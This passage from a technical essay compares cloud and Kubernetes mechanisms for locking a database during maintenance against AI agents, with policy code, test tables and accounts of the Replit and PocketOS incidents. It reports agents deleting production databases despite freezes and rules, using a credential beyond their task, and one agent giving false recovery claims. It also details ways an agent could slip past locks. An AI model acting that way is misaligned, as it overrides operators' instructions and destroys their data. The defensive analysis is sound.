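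Resources inherit tags through the same hierarchy. Google Cloud's *Services that support tags* lists Cloud SQL, Compute Engine (servers) and Cloud Run (applications). If a policy cannot target a resource directly, an administrator can tag its project. Dana could lock a database and its application with one tag on their project, but that would also lock everything else there that the rule covers. This works best if orders-db has a project to itself.

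Anyone with the right permissions can override an inherited tag, unlike a direct one, by attaching another value of the same key lower in the resource hierarchy. If Dana tagged the project with `maintenance: on`, an agent with the Tag User role on the value `off` and on the database could attach `off` to the database and unlock it. The company should therefore restrict every value of the key. It could also replace `matchTag` with `hasTagKey`, which matches any value, but then even `off` would lock a resource.

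Google Cloud recommends attaching a safe default value to the organization. A resource reverts to this value if somebody removes its own tag, so with `off` as the default, removing Dana's tag unlocks orders-db. For its most critical databases, the company could attach `on` to their folder. Only Dana's group could then change each database until an administrator attached `off` to it. This takes a single binding, whereas on AWS the company would have to tag every resource. However, moving a project out of the folder would change the tags it inherits and might unlock its databases.

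### Project liens

Deleting a project deletes everything in it. A tag on orders-db doesn't prevent this, because tags pass only from parent to child, so the project doesn't inherit the tag. A lien is a mark on a project that blocks its deletion until somebody removes the lien. Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* lists deletion as the only action a lien can block.

Each lien has a written reason and an origin, which defaults to the email address of the person who placed it. Dana could enter CHG-1042 as the reason. Anyone with the Project lien modifier role on the project can remove the lien, even if someone else placed it.

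### The orders-db example on Google Cloud

The application runs on Cloud Run, and the administrator has extended the deny rule to cover the permission to update Cloud Run services. Dana tags both orders-db and the application's service, then places a lien on the project.

Google blocks the agent's edit to the database's settings. Cloud SQL manages the disk, so the agent would have to delete the whole instance to remove it, and Google blocks that too. The agent cannot detach the tag because it lacks permission on the tag value. Google also blocks the release when the pipeline tries to update the application, but, as on Kubernetes, this may be too late to protect the tables.

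Dana, whose group is exempt, can keep changing the database. As on AWS, the lock does not cover commands sent to the database itself. Cloud SQL has permissions for logging in and running SQL through Google's interfaces. An administrator could withhold these permissions from the agent, but they do not control every connection that uses a database password.

### Azure's resource locks

Azure has a built-in lock that needs no tag or policy. An administrator places it on a resource, a resource group (a container for related resources) or a subscription, and everything inside inherits it. Microsoft's *Describe the purpose of resource locks* lists two types. A CanNotDelete lock, labeled "Delete" in the Azure portal, lets authorized users read and modify a resource but not delete it. A ReadOnly lock only lets them read it.

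Azure applies locks to everyone, including administrators. Of its built-in roles, only Owner and User Access Administrator can create or remove locks, according to *Configuring resource locks*, a chapter from the technical publisher Packt. An agent with the Contributor role, which can manage most resources, could therefore edit or delete an unlocked database but not remove a lock from one, while an agent with the Owner role could do both.

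Dana needs permission to place locks, but the User Access Administrator role would be excessive because it would also let Dana give other people access. A custom role limited to locks would be safer.

Azure locks apply to management operations, which go to a central address, `management.azure.com`. They do not apply to requests to read or change data, which go to the service's own address. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* gives the example of a ReadOnly lock on an SQL Database logical server. The lock prevents people from modifying or deleting the server, but they can still create, update and delete data in its databases.

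A ReadOnly lock works well if CHG-1042 only involves rebuilding indexes with SQL commands, because Dana can continue while Azure refuses the agent's changes to the server. If Dana has to move the database to a larger size, somebody must first remove the lock, which would also let the agent make changes.

ReadOnly locks can also block operations that look harmless. A ReadOnly lock on a storage account prevents users from listing the access keys, because Azure handles that request as a POST, a type normally used to submit data. An application that fetches its keys this way could stop working, so Dana should test a ReadOnly lock before placing it on a whole resource group.

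Azure deny assignments can exempt named people, but customers cannot create them directly. They can instead create a deployment stack, a set of resources that Azure manages as a unit, and Azure will create the deny assignment from the stack's deny settings. A company that already deploys orders-db in a stack could exempt Dana this way, but setting up a stack for one evening's maintenance would be a lot of work.

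### Refusing deletion by tag with denyAction

Azure also has tags, but administrators cannot write them into role definitions as they would on AWS. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization*, from a practitioner's blog, recommends a resource lock or Azure Policy's `denyAction` effect instead. Azure Policy is a policy engine that evaluates the properties of resources, including their tags. This rule, based on an example from Microsoft, refuses to delete SQL servers and databases that have a maintenance tag:

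```json
{
  "mode": "Indexed",
  "policyRule": {
    "if": {
      "allOf": [
        {
          "field": "type",
          "in": [
            "Microsoft.Sql/servers",
            "Microsoft.Sql/servers/databases"
          ]
        },
        { "field": "tags.maintenance", "exists": "true" }
      ]
    },
    "then": {
      "effect": "denyAction",
      "details": {
        "actionNames": ["delete"],
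        "cascadeBehaviors": { "resourceGroup": "deny" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`denyAction` can block only deletion, so the agent could still edit orders-db. The `cascadeBehaviors` setting determines what happens when somebody deletes the whole resource group. By default it is "deny", and Azure blocks the deletion of any group that contains a protected resource. If it is set to "allow", deleting the group also deletes the database, despite the tag. The setting works only in "Indexed" mode, which covers resources that support tags and locations.

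Microsoft describes two other ways to lose a protected resource. Deleting a parent resource also deletes its children, even if the policy protects them, so Dana must tag the logical server as well as the database. Deleting a whole subscription bypasses the policy too.

The tag is also easier to remove than a built-in lock, since permission to edit an Azure resource usually includes permission to edit its tags. Azure Policy can restore a missing tag with its `modify` effect. In Microsoft's *Tutorial* on tags, a rule copies a missing tag from the resource group but does not change an existing value. That is enough for the rule above, which checks only whether the tag exists. But the company then has to protect the resource group's tag, which can be removed in the same way.

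Microsoft explains that Azure Policy evaluates a resource's state regardless of who is changing it, so the rule cannot exempt Dana. This matters little unless CHG-1042 includes a deletion. The company also can't use `denyAction` to protect a built-in lock, because Azure exempts locks from the effect so that customers don't lock themselves out.

The built-in lock is the better choice for Dana's maintenance because it can block edits as well as deletions, and ordinary editors can't remove it. A tag-triggered rule is better for permanently protecting many resources, such as every production database, because an administrator writes it once and it covers each resource that gets the tag.

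### The orders-db example on Azure

On Azure, orders-db runs on SQL Database. Dana places a ReadOnly lock on its logical server, and the database inherits the lock. Azure then blocks the agent from deleting the database or changing its settings. As on Google Cloud, the service manages the disk.

The release succeeds because the application is a separate resource without a lock. Dana could lock the application too, and Azure would then reject management requests to update it. Neither lock would stop the pipeline from altering the tables, because the pipeline sends those commands straight to the database. To prevent that, Dana would have to suspend the pipeline's database account during the work or rely on a gate in the pipeline.

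The table compares the mechanisms on both providers.

| Mechanism | What it can block | Who can remove the mark | Can the lock holder still make changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google label | Nothing | Often anyone who can edit the resource | Yes, and so can the agent |
| Google tag with a deny policy | Management actions whose permissions are deniable | People with permission on both the tag value and the resource | Yes, if the policy exempts them |
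| Google project lien | Deletion of the project | People with the Project lien modifier role | Yes, except deleting the project |
| Azure CanNotDelete lock | Deletion | Owners, User Access Administrators and suitable custom roles | Yes, except deletion, but the agent can edit too |
| Azure ReadOnly lock | Management changes and deletion | The same roles as for CanNotDelete | Only to data |
| Azure deployment stack with deny settings | Management actions that the settings cover | People who can change the stack | Yes, if the settings exempt them |
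| Azure tag with `denyAction` | Deletion | Usually anyone who can edit the resource | Yes, except deletion, but the agent can edit too |

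## From 2022: Kubernetes rules inside the API server

Google's deny policies and Azure's locks are part of the provider's own interface, so customers don't have to run a separate checking program. Kubernetes users had to run one until December 2022, when version 1.26 introduced ValidatingAdmissionPolicy as an experimental feature. It lets the API server evaluate an administrator's rules without calling a webhook. It became stable in version 1.30, in April 2024, and has been on by default since.

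### Policies, bindings and parameters

Administrators write the rules in CEL, which Gatekeeper and Kyverno also accept. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes three kinds of object:

- A **policy** contains the rules and lists the types of object and the operations they apply to.
- A **binding** puts a policy into effect, for the whole cluster or only for certain namespaces or labels. It also sets what happens when a request breaks a rule. "Deny" refuses the request, "Warn" sends the caller a warning, and "Audit" adds a note to the cluster's log.
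- A **parameter object** is optional. It holds values that the rules use, such as a list of exempt groups, so that administrators can change them without rewriting the policy.

A policy without a binding does nothing, and one whose binding only warns or audits is a tag in OSHA's sense.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the proposal for the feature, lists the drawbacks of webhooks. Somebody has to run the webhook program, and every request it checks makes an extra trip over the network. Administrators must also choose between failing open and failing closed, with the risks of each. A rule inside the API server doesn't depend on a network connection. If the API server goes down, it accepts no changes, so an outage can't let changes past the lock.

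A rule can still fail if its expression produces an error, for example by reading a field that the object doesn't have. By default, the API server then rejects the request, though an administrator can configure it to ignore the error. Kubernetes also limits how much computation a rule can use, since a slow rule would slow down the API server.

These rules can do less than a webhook. They accept or reject a request but can't alter it, and they don't scan objects that are already stored. They can read the object, its namespace and the parameter object, but they can't search the rest of the cluster or call an outside system. A rule can therefore check that orders-db has the label CHG-1042, but not whether CHG-1042 is still open in ServiceNow.

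The team responsible for GOV.UK's publishing systems decided in August 2026 to keep using Gatekeeper's webhooks where possible, according to *Use of admission policy* (2026), although it counted speed and reliability among the strengths of the built-in rules. *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* explains that a company can also use both. Since version 3.16, Gatekeeper can generate built-in policies from its own templates, with its webhook as a backup in case the built-in rule fails open. This works only for templates written in CEL, so a lock written in Rego would have to stay on the webhook.

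### A maintenance lock for orders-db

The lock has to cover the database object and the volume claim that holds its disk. The policy starts with the types and operations it applies to:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: maintenance-lock.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ["postgresql.cnpg.io"]
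        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        resources: ["clusters"]
        operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      - apiGroups: [""]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
        operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
```

The next part, still under `spec`, finds the label's value before and after the request and checks who is asking:

```yaml
  variables:
    - name: before
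      expression: >-
        oldObject.metadata.?labels[?"maintenance"].orValue("")
    - name: after
      expression: >-
        request.operation == "DELETE" ? "" :
        object.metadata.?labels[?"maintenance"].orValue("")
    - name: working
      expression: >-
        "db-maintenance" in request.userInfo.groups ||
        request.userInfo.username ==
        "system:serviceaccount:cnpg-system:cnpg-manager"
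```

`before` comes from the old object and `after` from the proposed one. A deletion has no proposed object. Both variables are empty if there is no label, so Dana's label must have a value. `working` is true for members of Dana's group and for the CloudNativePG operator.

The policy ends with two rules, one for edits and one for unlocking. The API server accepts a request only if it satisfies both:

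```yaml
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        (variables.before == "" && variables.after == "") ||
        variables.working
      message: "Under maintenance. Contact the owner of the change record."
    - expression: >-
        variables.before == "" ||
        variables.after == variables.before ||
        authorizer.requestResource.check("unlock").allowed()
      message: "You may not remove or change this maintenance label."
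```

The edit rule lets anyone change an unlabelled object, but only Dana's group and the operator can change a labelled one or add the label.

The unlock rule applies when a request would remove the label, change its value or delete the labelled object. It uses `authorizer`, a variable that lets a rule check whether the caller has a given permission. Like "breakglass" in the webhook example, "unlock" is an invented action that administrators grant through a role:

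```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: unlock-orders-db
  namespace: orders
rules:
  - apiGroups: ["postgresql.cnpg.io"]
    resources: ["clusters"]
    resourceNames: ["orders-db"]
    verbs: ["unlock"]
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["persistentvolumeclaims"]
    resourceNames: ["orders-db-1"]
    verbs: ["unlock"]
```

The company gives this role to Dana and, as the named authority, to a duty manager who also belongs to `db-maintenance`. A colleague without the role can then work on orders-db during CHG-1042 but can't end the maintenance by removing the label. The Kyverno policy could not separate these two permissions. Several people can now share one label, as long as Dana checks that everyone has finished before removing it.

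Finally, a binding puts the policy into effect and records each refusal in the log:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: maintenance-lock-binding.example.com
spec:
  policyName: maintenance-lock.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

The agent isn't in Dana's group, so it would fail the edit rule even if its role allowed every action, including "unlock". But the company must not give it Kubernetes' `impersonate` permission, which could let it send requests as Dana.

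The lock can also prevent Dana from deleting a volume claim. One of Kubernetes' own controllers has to edit the claim to complete the deletion, and the edit rule would block that edit. Dana should take the label off a claim before deleting it, or the company should add the controller to `working`.

A rule can also read the labels of an object's namespace. If the company extended the policy this way, Dana could lock everything in the `orders` namespace with one label, including the application that the agent wants to release. The rule would have to list the object types it covers, because controllers constantly update pods and other objects in a running namespace. It would also have to protect the namespace's own label.

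### How the lock ends

If Dana wants the lock to end at 23:00, the policy can't do this alone, because none of the variables that Kubernetes documents for these rules holds the current time. CEL can compare two times stored in an object. But if Dana wrote "23:00" in an annotation, the rule could read it without being able to tell whether that time had passed.

Something outside the policy therefore has to end the lock. The simplest choice is a scheduled job that removes the label. Its account needs the unlock permission and must be listed in `working`. Unlike the policy, the job can call ServiceNow, so it can remove the label when somebody closes CHG-1042 instead of at a fixed time, which prevents the lock from ending while Dana is still working. If the job breaks, the label stays, which may delay the next person but doesn't expose the database. The agent must not be able to edit the job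 or use its account.

A company could instead have a job write the current time to a parameter object every minute, and the rule could compare the end time with that time. I think this is a worse design because anyone who could edit the object could end every lock in the cluster by entering a later time. If the company needs a fixed end time, Kyverno's clock function is safer, but it requires a running Kyverno webhook.

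### Cayou's two-step deletion guard

The maintenance lock protects orders-db's disk only while Dana's label is on it. *Preventing Destructive Automation in Kubernetes*, a post on SMS's company blog by infrastructure engineer Zachary Cayou, contains a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that protects objects from deletion at all times. One of Cayou's sample configurations covers the volume claims of a CloudNativePG database, so it would suit orders-db.

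The guard requires two steps to delete an object. Someone first adds the annotation `guardrailz.io/approved-by` to it, with their own username as the value, and the object can then be deleted. The policy accepts the annotation only from a caller who has permission to delete the object. Callers on a list of exempt accounts can skip the approval, and an emergency account bypasses the policy altogether.

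This works well against unintended deletions. Suppose a deployment tool deletes whatever is missing from its configuration files, and somebody removes the wrong file. The tool may send the same deletion every few minutes, but it won't write an approval. The guard also stops an engineer who types the wrong name in a command, because that claim has no approval.

The rule doesn't stop an agent that has permission to delete the claim, because that agent can also approve the deletion. An agent that reads about the missing approval in the refusal message could add the annotation and try again. Cayou wanted people to state their intent before destroying something, and didn't aim to restrict who could give that approval.

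The published code also has gaps that make the agent's task easier:

- The sample binding for volume claims covers only deletions. The rule about who may write an approval applies to updates, so it never runs for those claims. The agent could enter Dana's username.
- The deletion rule accepts any approval that isn't empty. If Dana had approved a deletion, the agent could carry it out.
- The sample configuration selects claims by a label, and the policy ignores edits that remove this label. The agent could remove it and then delete the claim without an approval.
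- The policy fails open. It sets `failurePolicy` to "Ignore", and its bindings set `parameterNotFoundAction` to "Allow", so deleting the parameter object removes the protection.

To exclude the agent, the company should first replace the check for permission to delete with one for an invented permission, such as "approve-deletion", that the agent doesn't have. The deletion rule should also require that the approval name the caller:

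```yaml
# When somebody sets the approval
object.metadata.annotations["guardrailz.io/approved-by"] ==
  request.userInfo.username &&
authorizer.requestResource.check("approve-deletion").allowed()

# When somebody deletes the object
oldObject.metadata.?annotations[?"guardrailz.io/approved-by"]
  .orValue("") == request.userInfo.username
```

The approval check won't run unless the binding covers updates as well as deletions. The policy also needs a rule against removing the label that selects protected claims.

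To make the guard fail closed, the company has to set the failure policy to "Fail" and `parameterNotFoundAction` to "Deny". Changing only `parameterNotFoundAction` isn't enough, because Kubernetes then applies the failure policy, which would still ignore the missing object. The company should first narrow the guard to a few types of object. As published, it matches every type that belongs to a namespace, so a mistake in a rule that failed closed could block a large part of the cluster.

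### Testing the rules

A faulty lock can go unnoticed for months because nobody attempts the change it should block. Sylva, an open-source project that builds cloud software for telecoms companies, had a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy to protect some of its objects from deletion. The policy contained a typing error, and no automated test checked whether it worked. Nobody noticed the error until a developer added tests, according to Sylva's *Fix cluster protection policy and convert tests for management cluster deletion protection*.

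Kubernetes rejects a new policy if its expressions contain syntax errors, but it reports misspelled fields only as warnings in the policy's status, where an administrator has to look for them. The check for misspelled fields doesn't cover custom resources, such as CloudNativePG databases, so Kubernetes wouldn't warn Dana's company about a misspelled field in a rule for orders-db. The check also skips rules that match types with an asterisk and covers at most ten types per policy.

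The effect of a typo in the rule depends on where it is. If the rule reads a misspelled field directly, it may produce an error, and a policy that fails closed would then refuse even Dana's changes, which somebody would soon notice. If the administrator misspelled the label as "maintenence", the rule would produce no error and would treat every object as unlabelled.

Published examples need testing too. Gatekeeper's documentation has a sample CEL rule that requires objects to have certain labels. It allows a request if either the old or the new version of the object has them. That works for creations and deletions, which have only one version, but it seems to let a caller remove a required label in an update, because the old version still has it. A lock should apply if either version has the label, but a rule that requires a label should not allow an update just because the old version has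 it.

For orders-db, the company could send these requests to a test cluster, using the dry-run option, whenever somebody changes the policy:

| Caller | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Edit a labelled database | Refused |
| Agent | Remove its maintenance label | Refused |
| Agent | Delete a labelled volume claim | Refused |
| Agent | Add the label to another database | Refused |
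| Agent | Edit an unlabelled database | Allowed |
| Dana's colleague | Edit a labelled database | Allowed |
| Dana's colleague | Remove its maintenance label | Refused |
| Dana | Remove the maintenance label | Allowed |

Testing requests that should succeed matters as much as testing those that should be refused. A policy that refused everything would pass the agent's first four tests, and one with inverted logic would fail the fifth. If the company has Gatekeeper generate its built-in policies, it should test deletions separately through the webhook and the generated policy, because each enforcement point has its own list of operations.

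### Protecting the rules themselves

An agent with permission to delete the binding could turn off the lock in one request and edit orders-db in the next. Another ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't prevent this, because Kubernetes doesn't apply such policies or webhooks to changes to policies, bindings and webhook configurations. If it did, a faulty rule could block all changes to itself, and nobody could repair it through the API server.

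Cayou adds finalizers to the guard's policy and bindings. A finalizer is a marker that somebody must remove before Kubernetes can complete a deletion. Cayou warns that this only makes deletion harder, since policies can't fully protect themselves, and advises restricting who can change bindings and parameter objects.

Kubernetes 1.36, released in spring 2026, added a stronger protection as an experimental feature. Administrators can put policies in files on the API server's disk, where nobody can change them through the API. The idea dates from an April 2020 proposal, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*.

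The administrator names a directory in the API server's configuration, and the server loads the policies from it before accepting any requests. If a file is invalid at startup, the server doesn't start. If somebody later saves an invalid change, the server keeps the last valid version and logs the error. These policies can cover changes to other policies because an administrator can always fix a faulty one by editing its file on the disk.

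Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* includes an example that protects other policies. It works as follows:

- It applies to updates and deletions of policies, bindings and webhook configurations.
- It reads the old version of the object and refuses the request if the label `platform.example.com/protected` has the value "true".
- Its own binding applies it to the whole cluster and denies requests that break the rule.
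- The names of the policy and its binding end in `.static.k8s.io`, which Kubernetes reserves for policies loaded from files.

If the company put this label on its maintenance policy and binding, the agent couldn't delete or edit either, or remove the label first, even with full control of the cluster.

The example exempts nobody, so the company's administrators would have to edit the file before they could change the maintenance policy. It also covers only Kubernetes' built-in types. Kyverno and Gatekeeper store their rules as custom resources, so the company would have to add those types to protect a lock written for either engine. The example doesn't cover roles either, so an agent that could add itself to an exempt group or grant itself the unlock permission could get past the lock without changing the policy.

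The company could instead put the maintenance lock itself in a file. Policies in files can't use parameter objects, which rules out Cayou's guard as published, but the lock for orders-db doesn't need any. The lock should work once its names are changed, and the agent then couldn't remove it through the API server. Administrators wouldn't see it through the API server either, so an engineer trying to explain a refusal would have to search the logs. If the cluster has several API servers, each reads its own files and Kubernetes doesn't synchronize them, so an agent could get a change through a server that lacked the file. Kubernetes publishes a fingerprint of each server's files so that administrators can spot differences.

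Kubernetes (2026) announced in August that the feature had reached beta in version 1.37. It is now on by default, according to Kubernetes' *feature gates*, but has no effect until an administrator supplies a directory. Before declaring it stable, the project wants feedback from at least two production users and at least two releases of stable production use. Version 1.38 is due on 16 December 2026, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026).

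Many companies rent their clusters from a cloud provider that runs the API server, and they generally can't put files on the server's disk, so they have to rely on Kubernetes roles to protect the lock. The agent's role should therefore not include permission to change policies, bindings or roles.

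## 2025 and 2026: AI agents restrained only by instructions

By 2025 administrators could use most of these locks, but writing an instruction took less effort, and AI agents could read it. In two widely reported incidents, at Replit in July 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026, an agent deleted a live database despite written rules. Neither database had an enforcement point that could block the deletion.

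### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an application with it. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), which meant that the agent should change nothing on the live system.

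Lemkin's instructions to the agent were very clear. One read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only messages, and the agent still had a working connection to the data. At the time, Replit gave each application one database for both development and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands.

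The database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Those figures come from the agent's admission, and the agent was unreliable. It also told Lemkin that Replit could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. SaaStr later used the same figures in its own account, so they are probably about right, and the lasting harm was mostly lost time.

Most of the locks described so far would not have helped, even if Replit had offered them, because the agent sent its commands directly to the database. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have needed to use the database's own permissions, for example by switching the agent to a read-only account. SaaStr wrote that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time.

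Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. The main one was to separate development databases from live ones, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit was soon testing this in beta. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database and can only read a replica, a copy that receives changes from the original but accepts none from the agent. This restriction is stronger than Lemkin's freeze because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. It also applies all the time, so nobody has to remember to turn it on.

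Changes can still reach the live data by two routes:

- **Publishing.** When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleted columns, to the live one. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. That is an approval rule, not a conflict rule. If Dana were repairing live records by hand, a colleague could still approve a release that altered the same tables.
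- **Outside databases.** Some applications use a database from another company and keep its password among their stored secrets. The agent can check those secrets, so it might be able to connect to that database and change it.

Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss ideas with the agent without changing any code. The default is still a mode that makes changes, now called Build mode, according to Replit's announcement as excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Plan Mode works as a code freeze only until somebody switches back to Build mode, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce one.

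### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. The founder published a detailed account the next day: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion happened in four steps:

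1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.
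4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the volume. That volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it in nine seconds.

Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS lost its recent backups too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

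In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, staff member Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site and had recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

#### What the instructions covered

When the agent explained its actions to Crane afterwards, it quoted a written rule against guessing and another that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the second rule did not cover deleting a disk, as the agent had done, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code.

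This makes PocketOS a different kind of failure from Replit. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and the agent made one. Nobody at PocketOS seems to have written a rule about disks, and the agent did not apply the git rule to them until after the deletion. People who write instructions have to foresee the dangerous action or trust the agent to recognise it. An enforced rule against deleting production volumes would have blocked the deletion whether or not the agent recognised the danger.

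#### What the token allowed

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that it also offered tokens with narrower access, and that this one had the broadest access available because the process for creating tokens did not make the choice of access obvious.

Railway's narrower tokens would have solved only part of the problem. Each works only in a particular workspace, project or environment (such as staging), but Abdelwahab describes no way to limit a customer's own token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the agent. But if PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, the token would have had to work in production, and it could probably then have deleted the production volume too.

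#### Whether a lock would have stopped the deletion

The deletion should have been stopped at Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Railway already let users restore a volume for 48 hours if it was deleted through the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Anderson's first condition, that the check must always be invoked, was meant to rule out this gap. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

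PocketOS needed permanent protection against deletion, similar to Azure's CanNotDelete lock. A maintenance lock would not have helped, because nobody was doing maintenance, so nobody had a reason to label the volume. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators disable certain actions, but at the time it had only two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet.

Even a lock might not have stopped the agent. This token gave it full access to the account, so it could perhaps have removed the lock first.

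Crane proposed requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and gave examples including a text message, an email and typing the volume's name. Typing the name is much weaker than the other two, because although it would make a person pause, an agent that can look up a volume's ID can probably look up its name too. A text or email helps only if it goes to a device or account that the agent can't use.

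### Three explanations for the deletions

People who discussed the incidents blamed the agents, the permissions or the interfaces. The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies.

If the agents were at fault, the remedy is better models and instructions. Crane objected that PocketOS was already using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules. Newer models may well make such mistakes less often, but an administrator can't read an instruction and confirm that it will hold, as one can with a ten-line policy.

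The agents' confessions don't help much in finding the cause. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the PocketOS agent that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation. An agent may have overlooked a rule, misread it or overridden it, and its apology could look much the same in each case. Each cause would need a different change to the model, but an enforcement point would block the deletion in every case.

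eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* emphasises permissions: prompts can guide an agent, but permissions determine how much damage it can do. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS deletion partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account nobody made that decision, because the company did not know what the token could do. Either way, the remedy is to give agents their own narrow credentials and keep other credentials out of their reach.

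Narrow permissions are necessary, but they don't replace a maintenance lock. An agent that clears alerts on orders-db needs permission to edit it on most days, and without a lock the agent would keep that permission during maintenance.

The third explanation is that the interfaces were unsafe, since one request could destroy a database immediately. On this view, the remedies are delays, confirmations and a way to undo deletions. Railway's 48-hour delay would probably have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, and it works even when nobody has labelled anything. It would help Dana less, because if the agent changed a setting of orders-db halfway through the maintenance, a grace period for deleted disks would not reverse the change or repair its effects.

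The people who gave these explanations also had interests to protect. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers. Railway admitted faults in its API, but its post also dwells on how agents misjudge their tasks and promotes Railway's products for agents. One is a server that gives agents a fixed set of tools, with short-lived credentials and no token stored on disk. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The server limits what an agent can do through it, but the PocketOS agent looked for a token elsewhere and sent its request straight to the API.

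### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Two incidents are enough to prove that written rules sometimes fail, but not to show how often they do. The security company Cyera has tried to gather more evidence. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of system failures. Cyera's researchers cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand.

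This left 344 cases that they considered verified and relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. The largest group of harms was 65 cases of deleted data or code, most involving coding agents that worked without a confirmation step.

The collection is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but several problems make it a poor basis for statistics:

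- The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 instead of 188. Some cases may count twice, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.
- Some cases rest on one user's complaint on GitHub, which nobody else may have checked.
- The cases are very mixed. They include robotaxis that stranded their passengers and a customer service chatbot whose records were publicly accessible.
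- The entry on PocketOS states that some data was permanently lost, a month after Crane and Railway had reported its recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, likewise reports significant data loss. First reports can remain in such databases after people have corrected them.

Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of posts that accompanied the launch of Agent Guardian, Cyera's product for this problem. Cyera therefore has little reason to define the danger narrowly, though that doesn't make the cases false.

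Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer, and publicity about earlier cases may have encouraged people to report new ones. They also argue, plausibly, that companies keep many incidents quiet, so the true number could be much higher.

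A rate of incidents can't be calculated because the total number of times agents worked on live systems, including the times nothing went wrong, is missing. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 65% of enterprises surveyed by the research firm EMA had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. The survey has the same limitation, since a company with one small incident in a year counts the same as a company with one every day. To get a rate, researchers need controlled tests in which they count every attempt.

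Halamish and Tokarev sorted their cases by the kind of harm, so their totals can't show how many a maintenance lock would have prevented. The cases they describe suggest that many were out of its reach:

| What happened | Could a maintenance lock have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| An agent at Amazon deleted and recreated part of a live environment while troubleshooting, which led to an outage of about 13 hours. | Possibly, through AWS permissions, if somebody had labelled the environment and the agent's role was not exempt. |
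| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted much of a user's Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. | No. Requests to delete files on a personal computer don't pass through a cloud provider or Kubernetes. |
| Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, between a user's trading accounts. The user had asked it only to close one position. | No. The user needed a limit on transfers at the exchange. |
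| An agent stuck in a loop made 2.3 million requests to a paid service over a weekend, at a cost of $47,000. | No. A spending cap would have stopped it. |

A company can decide whether to lock orders-db without knowing the accident rate. The lock takes Dana a few minutes, and recovering from the loss of the database in the middle of maintenance could take days. The rate matters more for measures that take much more work, such as having a person approve everything an agent does.

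### The orders-db example with only an instruction

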